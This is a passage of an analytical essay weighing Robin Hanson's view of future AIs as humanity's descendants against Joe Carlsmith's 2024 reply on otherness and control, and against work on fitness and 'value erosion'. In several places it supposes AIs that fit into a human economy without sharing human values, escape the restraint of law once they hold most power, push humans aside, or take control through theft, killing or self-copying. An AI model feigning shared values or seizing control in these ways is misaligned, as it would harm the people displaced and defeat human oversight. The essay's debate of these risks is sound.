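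Hanson thinks the fear of AI is mostly a fear of this future. In the fast-takeoff story, machines take the place of biological beings, change is even faster, and there is a single AI instead of a whole world. Hanson concedes that the last difference matters, since a single AI would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. But he says that even in the ordinary case, it is far from certain that older minds could retire peacefully on their investments.

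He says people have always feared change and would probably have voted against most of it if they had understood what was coming. If change has been good on the whole, that is partly because our ancestors did not foresee it and so did not stop it. He worries that if people see clearly what AI will bring, they will vote against this change, then the next one, until progress stops.

The fiftyfold increase is the weakest premise. It is plausible if AI causes most of it, but then Hanson is no longer comparing AI with a future that lacks it. A slower human future would give each generation time to argue with the next. Hanson could appeal to earlier jumps in growth, such as the industrial revolution, which didn't need AI. But he needs a fiftyfold jump to make human drift as abrupt as the change people fear from machines.

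In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson considers how we should feel about the outcome. He writes that evolved things tend to be wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even similar ones, but to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He classes future AIs as descendants because they don't exist yet.

Hanson means "descendants" literally. In the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, and that shares its tendency to produce more things like itself. A novel that inspires similar novels has descendants, and so does a kicked pebble that knocks others forward, though the pebble's line of descent soon ends. In Hanson's view, the descendants most worth indulging inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He thinks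 advanced AIs will do well by this standard because they are absorbing nearly everything in our culture that they can.

Hanson's own standard is less reassuring, because AIs that pushed people aside would greatly harm our other descendants, namely our children. Once future AIs live alongside us and compete for land and power, they will also be our rivals, and Hanson says that evolved creatures are wary of rivals.

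A reader of Hanson's post objected that he never explains why we should care about AI descendants. Evolution and tradition have made us care about our children, and broadening the definition of "descendant" doesn't extend that feeling to AIs. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick because the chick triggers its parental instincts, but it does so at the expense of its own line. Hanson could answer that the cuckoo inherits nothing from the warbler, whereas AIs do inherit from us. That distinction is fair, but it leaves open whether AIs inherit the things we value most, such as the capacity to enjoy anything.

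### Carlsmith's reply

Hanson has accused people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as an alien group and assuming the worst. Carlsmith replied in a 2024 essay on otherness and control. He takes the accusation seriously but points out that some differences do justify fear. Tolerance of different values, for example, doesn't require you to leave your children alone with a neighbour who likes to murder people.

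Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit into a human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have roughly human values. An employee can fit in well for the sake of the salary, without sharing the employer's values. Carlsmith also doubts that law would restrain AIs once they had most of the power to enforce it, and this doubt applies to Hanson's other essays too.

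In his more interesting reply, he grants, for the sake of argument, Hanson's forecast that human values will drift until our descendants care about nothing we could recognise as worthwhile. If we care about the future, that drift would give us a second problem rather than a reason to relax about AI, and we would have reason to influence the values of future humans as well.

Hanson could answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith considers this a poor test because almost anyone is glad to have their own values. Beings who wanted to maximize suffering would also be glad that we hadn't interfered with theirs. He asks instead whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood us fully. Perhaps we could persuade Aristotle that slavery was wrong. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards, and he had good reason to leave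 the future open.

But Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks values changed mostly through competition, chance and economic growth rather than reasoning. On that account, the Greeks might understand us completely and still be horrified, and we might react the same way to our own successors. Carlsmith asks why such an outcome would be good.

Nor does he think it is brainwashing to influence which values future people have. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and you divert it to a button that will create another, you haven't tampered with anybody's mind. He admits he is still uneasy about controlling the future in this way, and he credits Hanson with noticing the problem. He also wants to leave room for moral progress rather than freeze today's opinions.

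Carlsmith is more convincing about what follows from drift, but Hanson is more convincing about who would do the controlling. Influencing the future's values can mean a parent teaching a child to be kind or a world government deciding what every AI may think. Carlsmith's boulder analogy includes only one person who could push, while in reality many people with incompatible ideas of a good future would fight over which way to push.

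### Forecast and valuation

The fact that selection will favour something does not make it better. Assadi calls selective fitness and moral desirability "two different properties" and sees no reason to assume that they always go together. They often overlap, since the present world came largely from evolution and contains many good things. But if the best possible future is far better than a decent one, an imperfect match between fitness and desirability could lose most of the possible value. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, named this loss "value erosion".

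Hanson's choice of worries comes close to implying that whatever spreads is good, though he doesn't openly argue this. *Robin D. Hanson*, a biography on his university's website, says that he has recently focused on falling fertility and on cultural drift as its cause. So he is alarmed when human culture drifts towards having fewer people, but fairly relaxed about a drift towards AIs with unfamiliar values. The simplest explanation for both attitudes is that he cares a great deal about whether a line of descendants lasts and spreads. Someone who cares mainly about happiness, or about people continuing to exist, has no reason to worry more about falling fertility than about such AIs.

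Two people might both think there is an 80% chance that AIs with unfamiliar values will run most of the world in 2150, and both expect the transfer to be peaceful and the remaining humans to live comfortably. One sees this as children taking over the family business, while the other thinks humanity will have lost the only thing that gave its future any point. A better economic model wouldn't reduce their disagreement, because they already agree about what the economy will do.

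Other discoveries might change either person's mind. If AIs turned out to feel nothing, the first person might stop thinking of them as heirs. If they proved capable of friendship and delight, the second might mind the transfer less. The forecast of a peaceful transfer could also be wrong, and someone who would accept a peaceful one needn't accept AIs stealing from people or killing them.

Their view of the outcome doesn't settle which policies they support either. The one who dreads the outcome may still oppose a world government if the most likely one is a tyranny. The one who welcomes AI descendants may still support a ban on self-copying software, because a person can want AIs to inherit the world eventually without wanting them to take control of it now.
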